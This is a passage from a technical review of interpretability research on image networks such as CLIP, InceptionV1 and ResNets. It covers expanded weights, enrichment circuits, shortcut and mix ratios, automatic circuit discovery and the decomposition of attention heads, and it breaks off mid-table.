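The bigger problem is that expanded weights ignore the nonlinearities. Suppose unit A excites unit P with a weight of 1 and inhibits unit Q with a weight of −1, and both P and Q excite unit B with a weight of 1. The expanded weight from A to B is 1 − 1 = 0, so A seems irrelevant to B. But if P is active and Q is inactive on an image, raising A by 1 raises B by 1, because Q's ReLU keeps it at zero. If Q is active and P is inactive, raising A lowers B instead.

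Voss and colleagues found a real case of this in InceptionV1. Some units there detect the boundary between a finely textured area and a smooth one, whichever side the fine texture is on. Earlier units for fine texture can excite or inhibit these boundary detectors, depending on which side the texture is on. These effects cancel in the expanded weights, so fine texture looks irrelevant to the boundary detectors. Voss and colleagues suggest computing the gradient for a particular image instead, or looking for the largest gradient that any image can produce. In RN50, expanded weights ignore two ReLUs even within a single block, and more for each block further back.

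### Finding units with a meaningless word

To find a unit for a concept such as Trump, Hough, Liu and Ryan rendered the word as a 224 × 224 pixel image and averaged each channel's activation over all positions. The most active channel was a general text detector, so they subtracted each channel's activation for the meaningless string "eeeeee". Suppose the text detector's activation is 12 for "Trump" and 11 for "eeeeee", while a Trump unit's activations are 5 and 0, respectively. The differences are 1 and 5, so the Trump unit ranks first after the subtraction.

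Goh and colleagues had solved a similar problem by subtracting an average over 10,000 words. A single string is a rougher baseline, because a unit that responds to repeated letters will get too low a score for every word. This can change which unit ranks first for a given word, but not which word ranks first for a given unit, since the subtraction lowers all of that unit's scores by the same amount.

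They then used the 10,000 most common English words to build an index of the most active unit for each word and the most activating word for each unit. The index makes it practical to search a layer of 2,048 channels, but it favours units that respond to writing, so the channels they chose to study may not be typical of the layer.

### The shortcut ratio

Hough, Liu and Ryan also wanted a single number for how much of a unit's activation comes from the shortcut. They used

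$$r_k=\frac{s_k}{s_k+c_k}.$$

If the shortcut supplies 9 and the branch supplies 1, the ratio is 0.9. The ratio depends on the image, and they used the feature visualisation of the final unit. They took these visualisations from OpenAI Microscope, a website that shows them for the units of several networks, so they could compute the ratio for the whole layer without making any themselves.

The ratio can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the shortcut supplies 10 and the branch −2, the total is 8 and the ratio is 1.25. A ratio above 0.9 can therefore mean that the branch adds little, or that it suppresses part of what the shortcut supplies. These are different computations, so anyone studying what the last block does would want to count them separately.

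### Four channels

The study describes four channels in some detail:

| Channel | From the shortcut | From the branch | Final unit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | The word "you" | Bloody wounds | "You", apparently with wounds | 0.9966 |
| 2 | Hats | Trucks, swear words, some hats | Hats, "cap" and other words | Not given |
| 295 | Daisies | Monarch butterflies | Daisies | 0.98 |
| 11 | American football | Babies | Babies, some football | 0.15 |

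Hough, Liu and Ryan call channel 34 a clear enrichment circuit. The shortcut detects the written word "you", and the branch detects bloody wounds. They describe the final unit as a mix of the two. They don't know why the network combines these concepts, but find it interesting that the concepts separate so neatly one step earlier.

Their own measurement makes the case less clear, because the shortcut supplies 99.66% of the activation on the feature visualisation, nearly 300 times as much as the branch. They note that this fits the final unit's top photographs, all of which show "you", and its feature visualisations, most of which do. So there is good evidence that the branch detects wounds, but only weak evidence that the final unit does. Their definition of an enrichment circuit requires the unit to combine both facets, not just to receive two different inputs.

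Channel 2 is closer to the kind of unit the study was looking for. The final unit responds to pictures of hats and to words such as "cap", "caps", "famous" and "savage". The shortcut carries a detector for ordinary pictures of hats. The branch responds to trucks and swear words, and less strongly to hats. Hough, Liu and Ryan think this explains why the final unit responds to some explicit words. They don't list trucks among the things that activate the final unit. Perhaps the shortcut responds so strongly to hats that trucks never appear in the top images, or perhaps trucks have little effect on the final unit.

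Hough, Liu and Ryan also traced this channel further back. The hat detector that arrives along the shortcut is itself a sum, and one part of it, from the convolutional branch of the previous block, seems to detect hats with a woollen texture. The strongest excitatory inputs to that part are units for domes and for clothes racks or aisles, and the strongest inhibitory inputs are units for sombreros and boots. They suggest that the cap unit may get some of its roundness from the dome unit and that the network clearly distinguishes caps from sombreros.

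This is plausible but needs checking on real pictures, because the weights alone don't show how active the inputs are. If the dome unit has a weight of 2 but an activation of only 0.1 on a typical picture of a cap, it contributes 0.2. A fabric unit with a weight of 0.3 and an activation of 5 contributes 1.5, but a list of the largest weights might omit it.

In the branch of the last block, channel 2 gets its strongest excitation from units for skateboarders and cruise ships. The researchers could not find a single meaning for one of its two strongest inhibitory inputs. They call the other "computer chip", but note that it also responds to wind turbines, oil, shipping containers and other things. They say that these inputs explain the branch's response to skateboarders and heavy machinery "to some extent", but that the inputs' exact function is unknown, especially for the inhibitory ones.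 A negative weight from the "computer chip" unit might have nothing to do with computer chips. It may help the branch tell trucks from shipping containers, or it may be a side effect of packing many features into few units.

More recent work on language models treats such side effects as a serious obstacle. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out that a polysemantic unit's contributions to different features depend on the context. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call interference weights a central issue for explaining a model in general rather than its behaviour on one example. They started tracing individual examples mainly to avoid this problem. For channel 2, that would mean starting from a particular photograph of a cap and listing which inputs were active in it.

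Channel 295 is the opposite of an enrichment circuit. It responds to daisies both before and after the last block. The branch responds strongly to monarch butterflies, but no butterflies appear among the final unit's top images, and the shortcut supplies 98% of the activation. Hough, Liu and Ryan conclude that the last block learned a visual concept that was then either discarded by the network or masked by the shortcut's larger signal. The top images don't show which explanation is right, because if butterflies activate the final unit moderately, they would still affect the image vector without appearing among those images.

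For channel 11, the shortcut detects American football and the branch detects babies. The final unit responds most strongly to babies, but footballs also appear among its top images, and the ratio is 0.15. This is the best example of an enrichment circuit of the four, because both facets are visible in the final unit and both inputs contribute substantially. However, babies and football have no obvious connection, so the addition turns two specific detectors into a polysemantic unit. A multimodal unit would need two facets of the same concept. None of the four cases combines a name with a face, as a Trump unit might.

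### How the ratio can hide a facet

The 99.66% for channel 34 doesn't prove that its wound facet is unimportant. A detector for wounds should contribute almost nothing to a picture of the word "you". To see what the ratio can miss, consider two invented units with the same two inputs. They respond identically to the word "you", but differently to a picture of a wound:

| Unit and picture | Shortcut | Branch | Final activation | Ratio |
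|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A, "you" | 30 | 0.1 | 30.1 | 0.997 |
| Unit A, wound | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Unit B, "you" | 30 | 0.1 | 30.1 | 0.997 |
| Unit B, wound | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.63 |

Unit A is an enrichment circuit, because it has a real response to wounds that comes almost entirely from the branch. Unit B is a "you" detector with an irrelevant second input. In both cases, "you" activates the final unit much more strongly than a wound does, so the feature visualisation shows "you" and the measured ratio is 0.997. (A picture that contained both patterns would activate unit A even more, but the patterns compete for the same pixels, and the optimiser may settle on one of them.)

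Hough, Liu and Ryan say they are unsure how reliable the ratio is. They would like to repeat the measurement with the top 100 photographs for each final unit and average the contributions. This would use real pictures instead of a synthetic one, but it might not reveal the hidden facet. If a collection contains a hundred photographs of the word "you" that activate unit A above 10, no photograph of a wound will be among the top 100.

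A better test also uses the pictures that activate each input. Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, did this for a small ResNet trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Longon made one feature visualisation for the shortcut's input to a channel and another for the branch's output, and measured the final unit's activation on both. The mix ratio is

$$M_k=\frac{y_k(\text{picture for the shortcut})}{y_k(\text{picture for the branch})}.$$

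A value near 1 means the final unit responds about equally to both pictures, like an OR gate. A high value means the shortcut's feature passes through, and a low value means the branch's feature replaces it. Longon caps the ratio at 5. If the pictures in the table stand in for the visualisations, unit A has a mix ratio of about 3 and unit B has one of about 38, which the cap reduces to 5. The mix ratio therefore separates two units with the same shortcut ratio.

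Both measures still rely on synthetic pictures. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether InceptionV1 processes such pictures in the same way as photographs. They made feature visualisations for the network's output classes and compared the activations in each layer with those for photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the network, the activations for a visualisation and a photograph of the same class were about as dissimilar as those for photographs of two different classes.

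The similarity rose in the last third, which gives some support to a measurement in the last block of RN50. But Geirhos and colleagues warn that similar activations in a late layer don't have to come from the same paths, and the shortcut ratio is about paths. As an extreme example, they added a unit to InceptionV1 that sums two inputs, one of which responds to feathers in photographs and the other to doughnuts in synthetic pictures. A small classifier switches off whichever input doesn't match the type of image. On the unit's feature visualisation, the doughnut input would supply all of the activation, although it is inactive on almost every photograph. Nobody has suggested that CLIP contains such a switch, but the example shows that a ratio from one synthetic picture can be completely wrong for photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network but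 not for confirming a hypothesis about it.

Measuring many photographs is feasible. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) analyzes an ordinary ResNet-50 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. It uses integrated gradients, which adds up gradients over a series of small steps, here ten, to estimate how much each channel contributes to the score of the top class. The contributions add up to the score. For a layer of 2,048 channels, this gives more than 100 million numbers, compared with 2,048 for the shortcut ratio. The analysis measures what a channel contributes to the output rather than what the shortcut and the branch contribute to a channel, but $s_k$ and $c_k$ are even easier to record because the network already computes both.

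### How common enrichment is

Hough, Liu and Ryan found that about 86% of the channels in the final layer took over 90% of their input from the shortcut. The branch contributed at least 10% of the input to the other 290 or so channels. The second-to-last block behaved similarly. They conclude that enrichment circuits are the exception and that the network's representations have mostly solidified by the last two blocks.

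The top photographs support this to some extent. When the ratio was high, the photographs that activated a channel before and after the last block usually looked alike, while those for the branch often showed something unrelated. When the ratio was lower, the photographs before and after the block differed somewhat. However, top photographs can miss a weaker facet too. The 86% probably includes some channels like unit A. It certainly includes channel 34, which the study presents as a clear enrichment circuit, so a search for enrichment circuits using the ratio would have rejected it.

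Older work on ResNets makes it less surprising that a late block changes little. In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) studied four ResNets on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs. In two of them, the first few blocks changed the representation most, and removing most of the later blocks one at a time barely affected accuracy. In the other two, removing any single block had no drastic effect. They describe the later blocks as refining existing features rather than creating new ones.

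Jastrzębski and colleagues also found that small refinements can matter. In borderline cases, where a change in probability of less than 10% would make the prediction right or wrong, the next block corrected a considerable share of the images. Even in a near-identity block, a branch that supplies only 5% of a channel's input might similarly decide between two captions that match a picture almost equally well.

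Longon found almost the opposite in ResNet18. Many of its blocks had some channels that pass on the shortcut's feature, some that replace it and some that combine both. But in the last block, every channel had a mix ratio below 0.25, so the final units responded more than four times as strongly to the branch's picture as to the shortcut's. By that measure, the last block of ResNet18 overwrites its input instead of mostly passing it on as RN50's last block does.

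The cause of the difference is unclear because the two studies used different networks, training data and measures. ResNet18 was trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, so its last block may have more to do just before the classifier. Overwriting can also leave a channel's subject unchanged, because a strong branch can amplify what the shortcut already carries. Longon found that, in the last-block channels with mix ratios closest to 1, the shortcut and the branch seemed to have converged on similar features. Computing both ratios for both networks would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measures.

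Longon also reports a check that depends less on feature visualisations. In the blocks with a mixture of behaviours, channels that passed on the shortcut's feature had smaller weights in the last convolution of the branch and in the normalisation after it, so the branch seems to contribute little to those channels. If the 86% in RN50 are near-identity channels, they should have small weights too. Large weights would suggest that the branch contributes to these channels on images that the visualisations don't show.

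### Forward contributions

Hough, Liu and Ryan used expanded weights in two directions. Backward contributions are the weights from all the units of an earlier layer to one later unit. These weights looked roughly exponentially distributed, with many near zero and a few large ones. The small weights can add up, so having a few large ones doesn't justify a circuit diagram with only a few inputs. If the sizes of 2,048 weights follow an exponential distribution, the ten largest account for only about 3% of the total. Voss and colleagues mention the same long tail of small weights in InceptionV1 and say they don't know how much it matters.

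Forward contributions are the weights from one earlier unit to all the channels of a later layer. Their distribution was closer to a bell curve, with roughly equal numbers of positive and negative weights. When the later layer was the last convolution and the researchers chose progressively earlier starting units, fewer weights were near zero, and the distribution gradually split into a positive peak and a negative one. They call the early units more "versatile" because each one contributes more strongly to more of the later features. That makes sense for units that detect edges or colours, which are relevant to almost every object.

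They then kept the starting unit fixed and moved the later layer forward through the network. For all three starting units they show, the distribution kept a single peak until the last convolution, where it suddenly split in two. They had expected the two peaks to appear gradually again. They didn't see a sudden split at the last convolution of any other block, though they stress that they checked only a few examples. They tentatively suggest that most of the network builds versatile features and the last convolution combines them.

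This explanation is hard to reconcile with the 86%. If the network assembles its features in the last convolution, most final channels should depend on that convolution's output, but by the shortcut ratio they hardly do. Both findings could be true if the excitatory and inhibitory inputs mostly cancel on a typical image, or if the branch matters on images that the visualisations don't show. The expanded weights also ignore the ReLUs, which may block many of the paths, so large weights could correspond to little actual activity.

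The two peaks might also come from the last convolution alone. Suppose the expanded weight from an early unit $i$ to a final channel $j$ is roughly a product $a_i b_j$, where $a_i$ depends only on the early unit and $b_j$ only on the channel. If the values of $b_j$ form two groups, one around 1 and the other around −1, every early unit will have a distribution with two peaks. The peaks for the three starting units would then reflect a single property of the layer rather than three versatile features. The last layers of image networks can have other unusual weight patterns. Voss and colleagues found horizontal bands in the weights of the last few layers of networks that end by averaging over all positions. CLIP uses attention pooling instead of a plain average, but this may still shape the weights of the convolution before it. Researchers could test the product explanation by checking whether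 every early unit splits the final channels into the same two groups, allowing for the signs of the groups to be swapped.

### Testing an enrichment circuit

Hough, Liu and Ryan picked four channels, 0.2% of the final layer, because they were interesting. These channels show that enrichment can occur, but not how common or important it is. The researchers also didn't perform ablations, which would show whether a facet disappears when the input that supposedly carries it is removed.

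To test whether channel 34 is an enrichment circuit, one would collect photographs of wounds and pictures of the word "you", then replace the branch's contribution to the channel with its average over many ordinary images. If the channel is an enrichment circuit, its response to wounds should largely disappear, while its response to "you" should hardly change. Replacing the shortcut's contribution should have the reverse effect. To test whether the circuit contributes to recognition, one would check whether replacing the branch's contribution also lowers the score of a caption such as "a photo of a wound". That score might stay almost the same even if the circuit is real, because other channels may also detect wounds.

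In a related experiment, Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, studied channels that seem to add a small version of a feature from the shortcut to a larger version of the same feature from the branch, so that the final unit responds to both sizes. To find such channels, Longon required that enlarging the shortcut's picture made the branch respond more strongly, and that the final unit's responses to the two pictures differed by less than a factor of 1.5. About 18% of the channels in each of two middle blocks met both criteria.

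Longon replaced these channels' activations with their averages and measured the network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs enlarged by different amounts. For comparison, Longon did the same with equally many random channels that had not met the criteria. Because the selected channels might simply be more useful in general, Longon tried to choose random sets that did more damage on photographs of normal size. Longon managed this in one block but had to relax the requirement slightly in the other. On enlarged photographs, replacing the selected channels' activations did disproportionately more damage than replacing those of the random ones. The effect was small but consistent across all enlargements, and Longon regards the causal link as tentative.

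The equivalent for CLIP would be to ablate channels that appear to combine a picture with a written word, and compare the effect with ablating random channels, using both pictures and images of written words. The random channels are an important control because removing almost any set of units from a late layer will lower some scores.

Researchers can also measure the branch's effect on the image vector without changing the network. Wherever a final channel is active, its activation is exactly $s_k+c_k$, and attention pooling turns that activation into a contribution to the image vector. For a given image and its attention shares, this contribution splits exactly into a part from the shortcut and a part from the branch. For channel 34, the inner product of the branch's part with the text vector for "wound" would show how much the branch adds to that score on a real photograph of a wound.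 Hough, Liu and Ryan stopped their analysis at the final unit, so they didn't measure this. Repeating the measurement for every channel and every earlier input is too much work by hand, and later researchers have automated the tracing.

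## Automatic discovery of circuits between units

*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) automates the tracing of circuits, which researchers had done by hand. A researcher supplies a few dozen images of a concept, and the algorithm returns a set of units in several successive layers. Later researchers have changed most parts of this early method, but its logic is easy to follow.

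### Functional connectivity

The weight connecting two units is fixed after training, so it is the same for every image. Functional connectivity is how much a unit's activation depends on a unit in the previous layer, for a given set of images. For example, the dome unit has a large weight into RN50's hat detector, but that weight has little effect on the detector when a photograph barely activates the dome unit.

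Rajaram and colleagues measure functional connectivity with a score they call cross-layer attribution. For an image $x$, a unit $m$ in one layer and a unit $n$ in the next, it is

$$A_{m,n}(x)=|a_m|\cdot\frac{\partial\lVert a_n\rVert_2}{\partial a_m}.$$

The first factor is the size of $m$'s activation. The second is the rate at which $\lVert a_n\rVert_2$, the square root of the summed squares of $n$'s activations over all positions, would change with $a_m$. The score is therefore high only when $m$ is active and also influences $n$. Unlike expanded weights, the derivative is computed on a real image, so it counts only the paths that the ReLUs leave open on that image. Averaging over all the images gives a table of scores for each pair of neighbouring layers.

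The algorithm then chooses $k$ units in every layer. In the first layer, it picks the $k$ units with the largest total scores to all units in the second layer. In each later layer, it picks the $k$ units with the largest total scores from the units chosen in the previous layer. It then refines the selection by going backward through the layers, picking the units with the largest total scores to the chosen units in the following layer, and then forward again. It repeats this until a full sweep changes nothing.

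Suppose units P, Q and R feed units X, Y and Z, and $k$ is 1:

| Unit | Activation | Derivatives (X, Y, Z) | Scores (X, Y, Z) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 | 3.0, 2.4, 3.6 | 9.0 |
| Q | 4 | 0, 0.2, 1.8 | 0, 0.8, 7.2 | 8.0 |
| R | 0.1 | 5, 4, 6 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 | 1.5 |

P has the largest sum, so the algorithm starts there and moves to Z, where P's score is highest. It then looks for Z's best input, which is Q (7.2) rather than P (3.6), so Q replaces P. Q's best output is again Z, so the circuit settles on Q and Z. Ranking units by activation would have kept P, which affects everything a little, while ranking them by weight would have chosen R, which is nearly inactive on these images.

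The refinement doesn't always find the strongest pair. If P's score with X were 5 instead of 3, the algorithm would start with P, move to X, find that P is also X's best input, and stop, although Q and Z have a higher score. The algorithm also tends to leave out inhibitory connections, because it looks for the largest sums and their scores are negative. In the RN50 hat detector, it would omit the sombrero and boot units, which may keep the detector specific to caps.

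To check the algorithm, Rajaram and colleagues ran it on InceptionV1 with 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, and five units per layer. The algorithm recovered all four units of the car circuit that Olah and colleagues had traced by hand, plus others that respond to parts of cars.

### Composite images with known parts

Recovering one well-known circuit is a limited test, and the correct circuit is unknown for most concepts. Rajaram and colleagues therefore built CatFish, a data set whose classes are made of known parts. They chose ten ImageNet classes, such as tabby cat, pajama, joystick and sports car, and combined them into 20 pairs. For each "tabby-pajama" image, they shrank a photograph of a tabby cat and one of pajamas to 100 × 100 pixels and placed them, without overlap, on a plain 300 × 300 background. They fine-tuned InceptionV1 on 60,000 such images, 3,000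 per class.

The algorithm searched the last three layers for the tabby circuit, using 25 images that each contained two tabbies. If the circuit represents the concept of a tabby, disabling it should impair recognition of every class that includes a tabby without affecting recognition of other classes.

They disabled circuits by edge pruning. They first ran the image normally and saved the activations of the circuit's first two layers. They then set the circuit's first-layer units to zero and recomputed the second layer. Finally, they restored every second-layer unit outside the circuit to its saved value and ran the rest of the network. This removed only the input that the circuit's second-layer units received from its first-layer units.

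Rajaram and colleagues plot the resulting accuracies as curves over many circuit sizes, and the order of the methods is clear:

| How the units were chosen | Classes with the concept | Classes without it |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Negligible effect | Negligible effect |
| Largest weights | Negligible effect | Negligible effect |
| Largest activations | Accuracy falls | Small rise |
| Cross-layer attribution | Accuracy falls much further | Small rise |

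The small rises make sense because the model stops wrongly predicting tabby classes. The weight method may work better than its row indicates. Olah and colleagues started from a unit they already knew detected cars, while this comparison used the units with the largest weights in each layer.

The network's mistakes after pruning are more convincing evidence than its accuracies. When shown an image of a sports car and a loafer with the sports car circuit disabled, the network still recognized the loafer but not the car, and assigned roughly equal probability to every class that contains a loafer. The circuit for a composite class also overlapped heavily with the combined circuits for its two parts, so the network seems to reuse the same units for an object, such as a tabby, in different classes.

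CatFish is an easy test, though, because the two objects never touch and the labels reward the network for keeping them apart. It shows that the algorithm can find separate circuits where they exist, but not that a network trained on captions has such cleanly separated ones. Even in CatFish, the circuit had no clear boundary. The probability of the correct class declined gradually as the researchers removed larger and larger tabby circuits, so where the circuit ends depends on the researcher's choice of $k$.

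### Pruning the written word from CLIP

CLIP can mistake an apple for an iPod if the apple has a paper label saying "iPod" on it. Rajaram and colleagues reasoned that if CLIP has separate circuits for the object and the writing, it should be possible to remove the writing circuit and keep the object circuit. They tested this on traffic lights, with CLIP choosing between "red" and "green". Their data contained real traffic lights, ordinary ImageNet photographs overlaid with "red traffic light" or "green traffic light", and traffic lights with the wrong colour written on them. The overlays varied in font size, colour and position, so the overlaid ImageNet photographs have little in common except the writing. They used 50 images to find circuits and 100 to test them.

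They tried three layers of the encoder and a range of circuit widths. Pruning 6% of the edges in layer 3 raised CLIP's accuracy on the traffic lights with misleading text from 3% to 87%. There are only two answers, so a model with no relevant information would get about 50%. CLIP therefore almost always followed the text before pruning, and could still detect the lamp's colour once the text circuit was gone. The 87% may be somewhat too high if the researchers chose the layer and width on the same test images. It also comes from one pair of labels, so it is weak evidence about other words and objects.

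This experiment used a harsher intervention, circuit pruning, which sets the circuit's units to zero in every layer of the circuit and restores all other units in those layers to their normal values. The restoration overwrites any effect the earlier zeros have on later units, so the rest of the encoder receives normal activations except for the zeros in the circuit's last layer. Zeroing only the units in that last layer should therefore have the same effect. The experiment is good evidence that these units carry the misleading text, but it doesn't test the connections that lead to them. Edge pruning, which the CatFish experiment used, does test connections.

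The circuit here was selected using images, but in CLIP a sentence could in principle be used instead. Rajaram and colleagues define a circuit by the intermediate feature it computes, not by an output class, and mention that this definition allows selection by text. One could, for instance, treat the score of the sentence "a photo of a wound" as an extra unit after the last layer and trace back from it. They didn't try this, and Rajaram's poster on the work lists text-based detection among the next steps. The poster also lists two limits of the method. It needs a well-defined set of images, and it forces the same kind of dense circuit, with a preset number of units per layer, on every concept.

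### Gradients and interventions

An attribution score can differ from the effect of an ablation because a derivative describes a very small change and an ablation is a large one. Suppose a later unit computes $\text{ReLU}(m-3)$ and $m$ is 5. The derivative is 1, so the attribution score, $m$ times the derivative, is 5. But setting $m$ to zero lowers the later unit only from 2 to 0. At $m=2.9$ the score is zero, although a slightly larger $m$ would activate the later unit. Attribution is attractive because one backward pass gives the scores of many units, whereas ablation needs a new computation for each unit.

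*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) sets each unit to zero and records how much the activation of every unit in the next layer falls. It also requires that the two units share more of their top images than average. The search starts from units that are unusually active on a single picture and runs forward, using statistical thresholds instead of a fixed $k$. It returns a separate circuit for each starting unit. A photograph of a scoreboard produced 17 circuits, including ones for sky, flags and a clock.

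In a CLIP vision transformer, ablating the units in these circuits lowered accuracy from 62.19% to 23.78%, while ablating equally many random units left it at 59.75%. Random units are a weak control because the search begins with highly active units, and the CatFish test had already shown that removing the most active units does damage even without tracing a circuit. A fairer control would remove equally active units that the search had rejected. Kwon and colleagues also compared their ranking of edges in the last block of a ResNet-50 with the older, gradient-based ranking of Rajaram and colleagues. They concede that the older ranking gave slightly steeper curves when they removed or inserted the top edges first. The main gain from their method is therefore probably finer circuits rather than more accurate ones.

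The rule about shared top images also has a drawback, because it keeps circuits readable by excluding the kind of combination that makes up an enrichment circuit. In channel 34 of RN50, for example, the branch responds to wounds, while the final unit's top images all show the word "you". The branch and the final unit share almost no top images, so the rule would probably discard the connection.

Real interventions had a clearer benefit in transformers. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) traces edges between attention heads and whole MLP blocks instead of between units. Each photograph is paired with a copy in which the object has been painted over with plausible background. For each edge in turn, the method replaces the value it carries with the value from the painted-over copy, and drops the edge if the score of the correct class hardly changes. In an ordinary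 ViT-B, the remaining circuits kept nearly perfect accuracy with under 10% of the edges. Circuits from the best gradient approximation needed about ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy.

This experiment measures something different from the ablations by Rajaram and by Kwon. Removing a circuit shows whether the network needs it, while disabling everything else shows whether the circuit is enough by itself, a property called faithfulness. If two circuits can each recognise a zebra on their own, the network still recognises zebras when either one is removed.

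Żukowska and colleagues also repeated the defence against misleading text on an open reproduction of CLIP, with 13 words instead of two colours. Large written words fooled the unmodified model 39.1% of the time. Along the circuit's edges, the researchers subtracted the average difference between images with and without the text, which reduced the rate to 2.8%. They had chosen the strength of the subtraction to cut successful attacks by about 90%, so the more informative result is that accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. The same treatment of edges outside the circuit reduced attacks only when it also badly damaged the model.

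### Different images, different circuits

A circuit traced from photographs of crocodiles on riverbanks may include units that respond to mud. To see how much the choice of images matters, Żukowska and colleagues traced each class 20 times, with a new sample of 128 photographs each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in at least one of them. The overlap was between 0.6 and 0.8. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 80 have an overlap of 80/120, or 0.67, so about one edge in five differed between runs.

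They interpret this as redundancy, meaning that the network can recognise a class in several partly overlapping ways and a search finds one of them. That may be part of the explanation, but the overlap rose steadily as they increased the sample from 8 photographs to 128, which suggests that some of the variation is sampling noise.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a remedy that works with any search method. They delete each image with a probability of 60%, run the search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A unit stays in the circuit only if the evidence is strong enough that it would appear in more than 95% of such runs. This comes with a mathematical guarantee that the decision would survive $r$ changes to the image set, where

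$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor,$$

$\tau$ is the required share of runs and $p$ is the probability of deletion. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, the fraction is 1.17, which rounds down to 1. The guarantee in the main vision experiments therefore covers adding, removing or replacing a single image.

For a ResNet-101 on ImageNet, filtering raised circuit accuracy from 83% to 95% and made the circuits 52% smaller. In the circuit for digital watches, the stable units responded to watch faces, while many of the discarded ones responded to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues haven't tested the method on CLIP.

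Those accuracies are higher than the full network's, which is 78%. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the full network gets 7% and the filtered circuits get 94%. A circuit can score higher than the full network because the researchers test it only on images of its own class. The crocodile circuit, for example, leaves out the units for logs and lizards, which removes competing answers, and a network that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100% on this test. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the circuit can tell a crocodile from anything else. Żukowska and colleagues also score each circuit on its own class, but they checked this ability by merging the circuits of two classes, and the merged circuit could tell those two classes apart.

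### Polysemantic units

If a unit responds to both cats and cars, a search with pictures of cats will include it, and ablating it will also hurt the recognition of cars. Żukowska and colleagues argue that edges are better suited to this problem, because one can cut the unit's connection to a later cat detector without cutting its connection to a car detector. This helps only if the unit contributes to recognizing cats and cars through different units in the next layer. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025) also extracts connections for each output category, in convolutional networks such as AlexNet.

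Another option is to replace the units with learned features before tracing circuits. Chen, Li and Peng (2026) do this for CLIP in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, and find that neither the weights between features nor how often features are active together is sufficient alone. Ablating the ten most important features for a class lowered accuracy from 60% to 48% when they ranked features by weight, to 50% when they ranked them by co-activation, and to 22% when they ranked them by the product of the two.

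The edges that Żukowska and colleagues trace in CLIP don't solve the problem alone either, because each edge connects whole attention heads or MLP blocks, which handle far more than one concept. Their circuits varied most in the edges that start from attention heads, and interpreting such an edge requires knowing what that head contributes.

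## Late attention heads in CLIP vision transformers

An attention head adds a vector to the residual stream, and researchers can calculate how much it contributes to the image vector. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) calculates these contributions for the layers, heads and image patches of CLIP's vision transformers. It then describes the heads in words by comparing their outputs with the text encoder's embeddings of sentences.

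### Direct effect

The direct effect of a component is what it adds to the final image vector without passing through later components. The class token's last state is its starting value plus everything the layers added to it, so if $P$ is the projection that turns this state into the image vector $u$, then

$$u=Pz_0+\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}Pa_\ell+\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}Pm_\ell ,$$

where $z_0$ is the class token's starting value, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what the attention heads and the MLP of layer $\ell$ add to it.

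The attention terms split further. Head $h$ of layer $\ell$ gives each token $i$ a share $\alpha_{i,\ell,h}$ of its attention and multiplies the token by a fixed matrix $W_{\ell,h}$. Therefore

$$Pa_\ell=\sum_{h}\sum_{i=0}^{N}c_{i,\ell,h},\qquad c_{i,\ell,h}=\alpha_{i,\ell,h}\,P\,W_{\ell,h}\,\text{LN}(z_{i,\ell-1}).$$

Token 0 is the class token and the other $N$ are patches. ViT-L/14 has 24 layers of 16 heads and 257 tokens, so one image produces almost 100,000 of these vectors, one for each combination of layer, head and token. Summing them over tokens gives each head's contribution, and summing them over layers and heads gives each patch's contribution.

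The normalisation before the projection rescales the class token by an amount that depends on the image. Gandelsman and colleagues record this amount, absorb it into $P$, and divide the leftover constants equally among the attention terms. The sum is then exact for an image the network has already processed, but, as with the attention pooling in RN50, it doesn't predict what would happen if the attention shares or the scale changed.

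To see how one head's share of a class score comes out, take the two captions from the first section, "a sleeping cat" with the vector (0.8, 0.6) and "a red bicycle" with (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the image vector is the sum of two heads and a remainder:

| Term | Vector | "Cat" score | "Bicycle" score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Head B | (1, −1) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
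| Everything else | (1, 2) | 2.0 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Image vector | (4, 2) | 4.4 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

Head A supplies half of the cat score and head B less than 5%. But cat is the predicted class because its score leads by 0.4. Head B contributes 0.4 to that lead, and the contributions of head A and the remainder cancel out. A head that raises every class score equally can supply a large share of one score without affecting which class is predicted.

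### Which layers write to the output

To find out which components have a large direct effect, Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation. They replaced a component's direct contribution with its average over the ImageNet validation images and measured zero-shot accuracy again. A contribution that is the same for every image survives this treatment, so a fall in accuracy reflects the part that varies. They tested three models from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, all trained on the public data set LAION-2B. First they replaced all the MLPs at once:

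| Model | Accuracy before | MLPs replaced by their means | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 3.18 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 1.13 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 1.65 |

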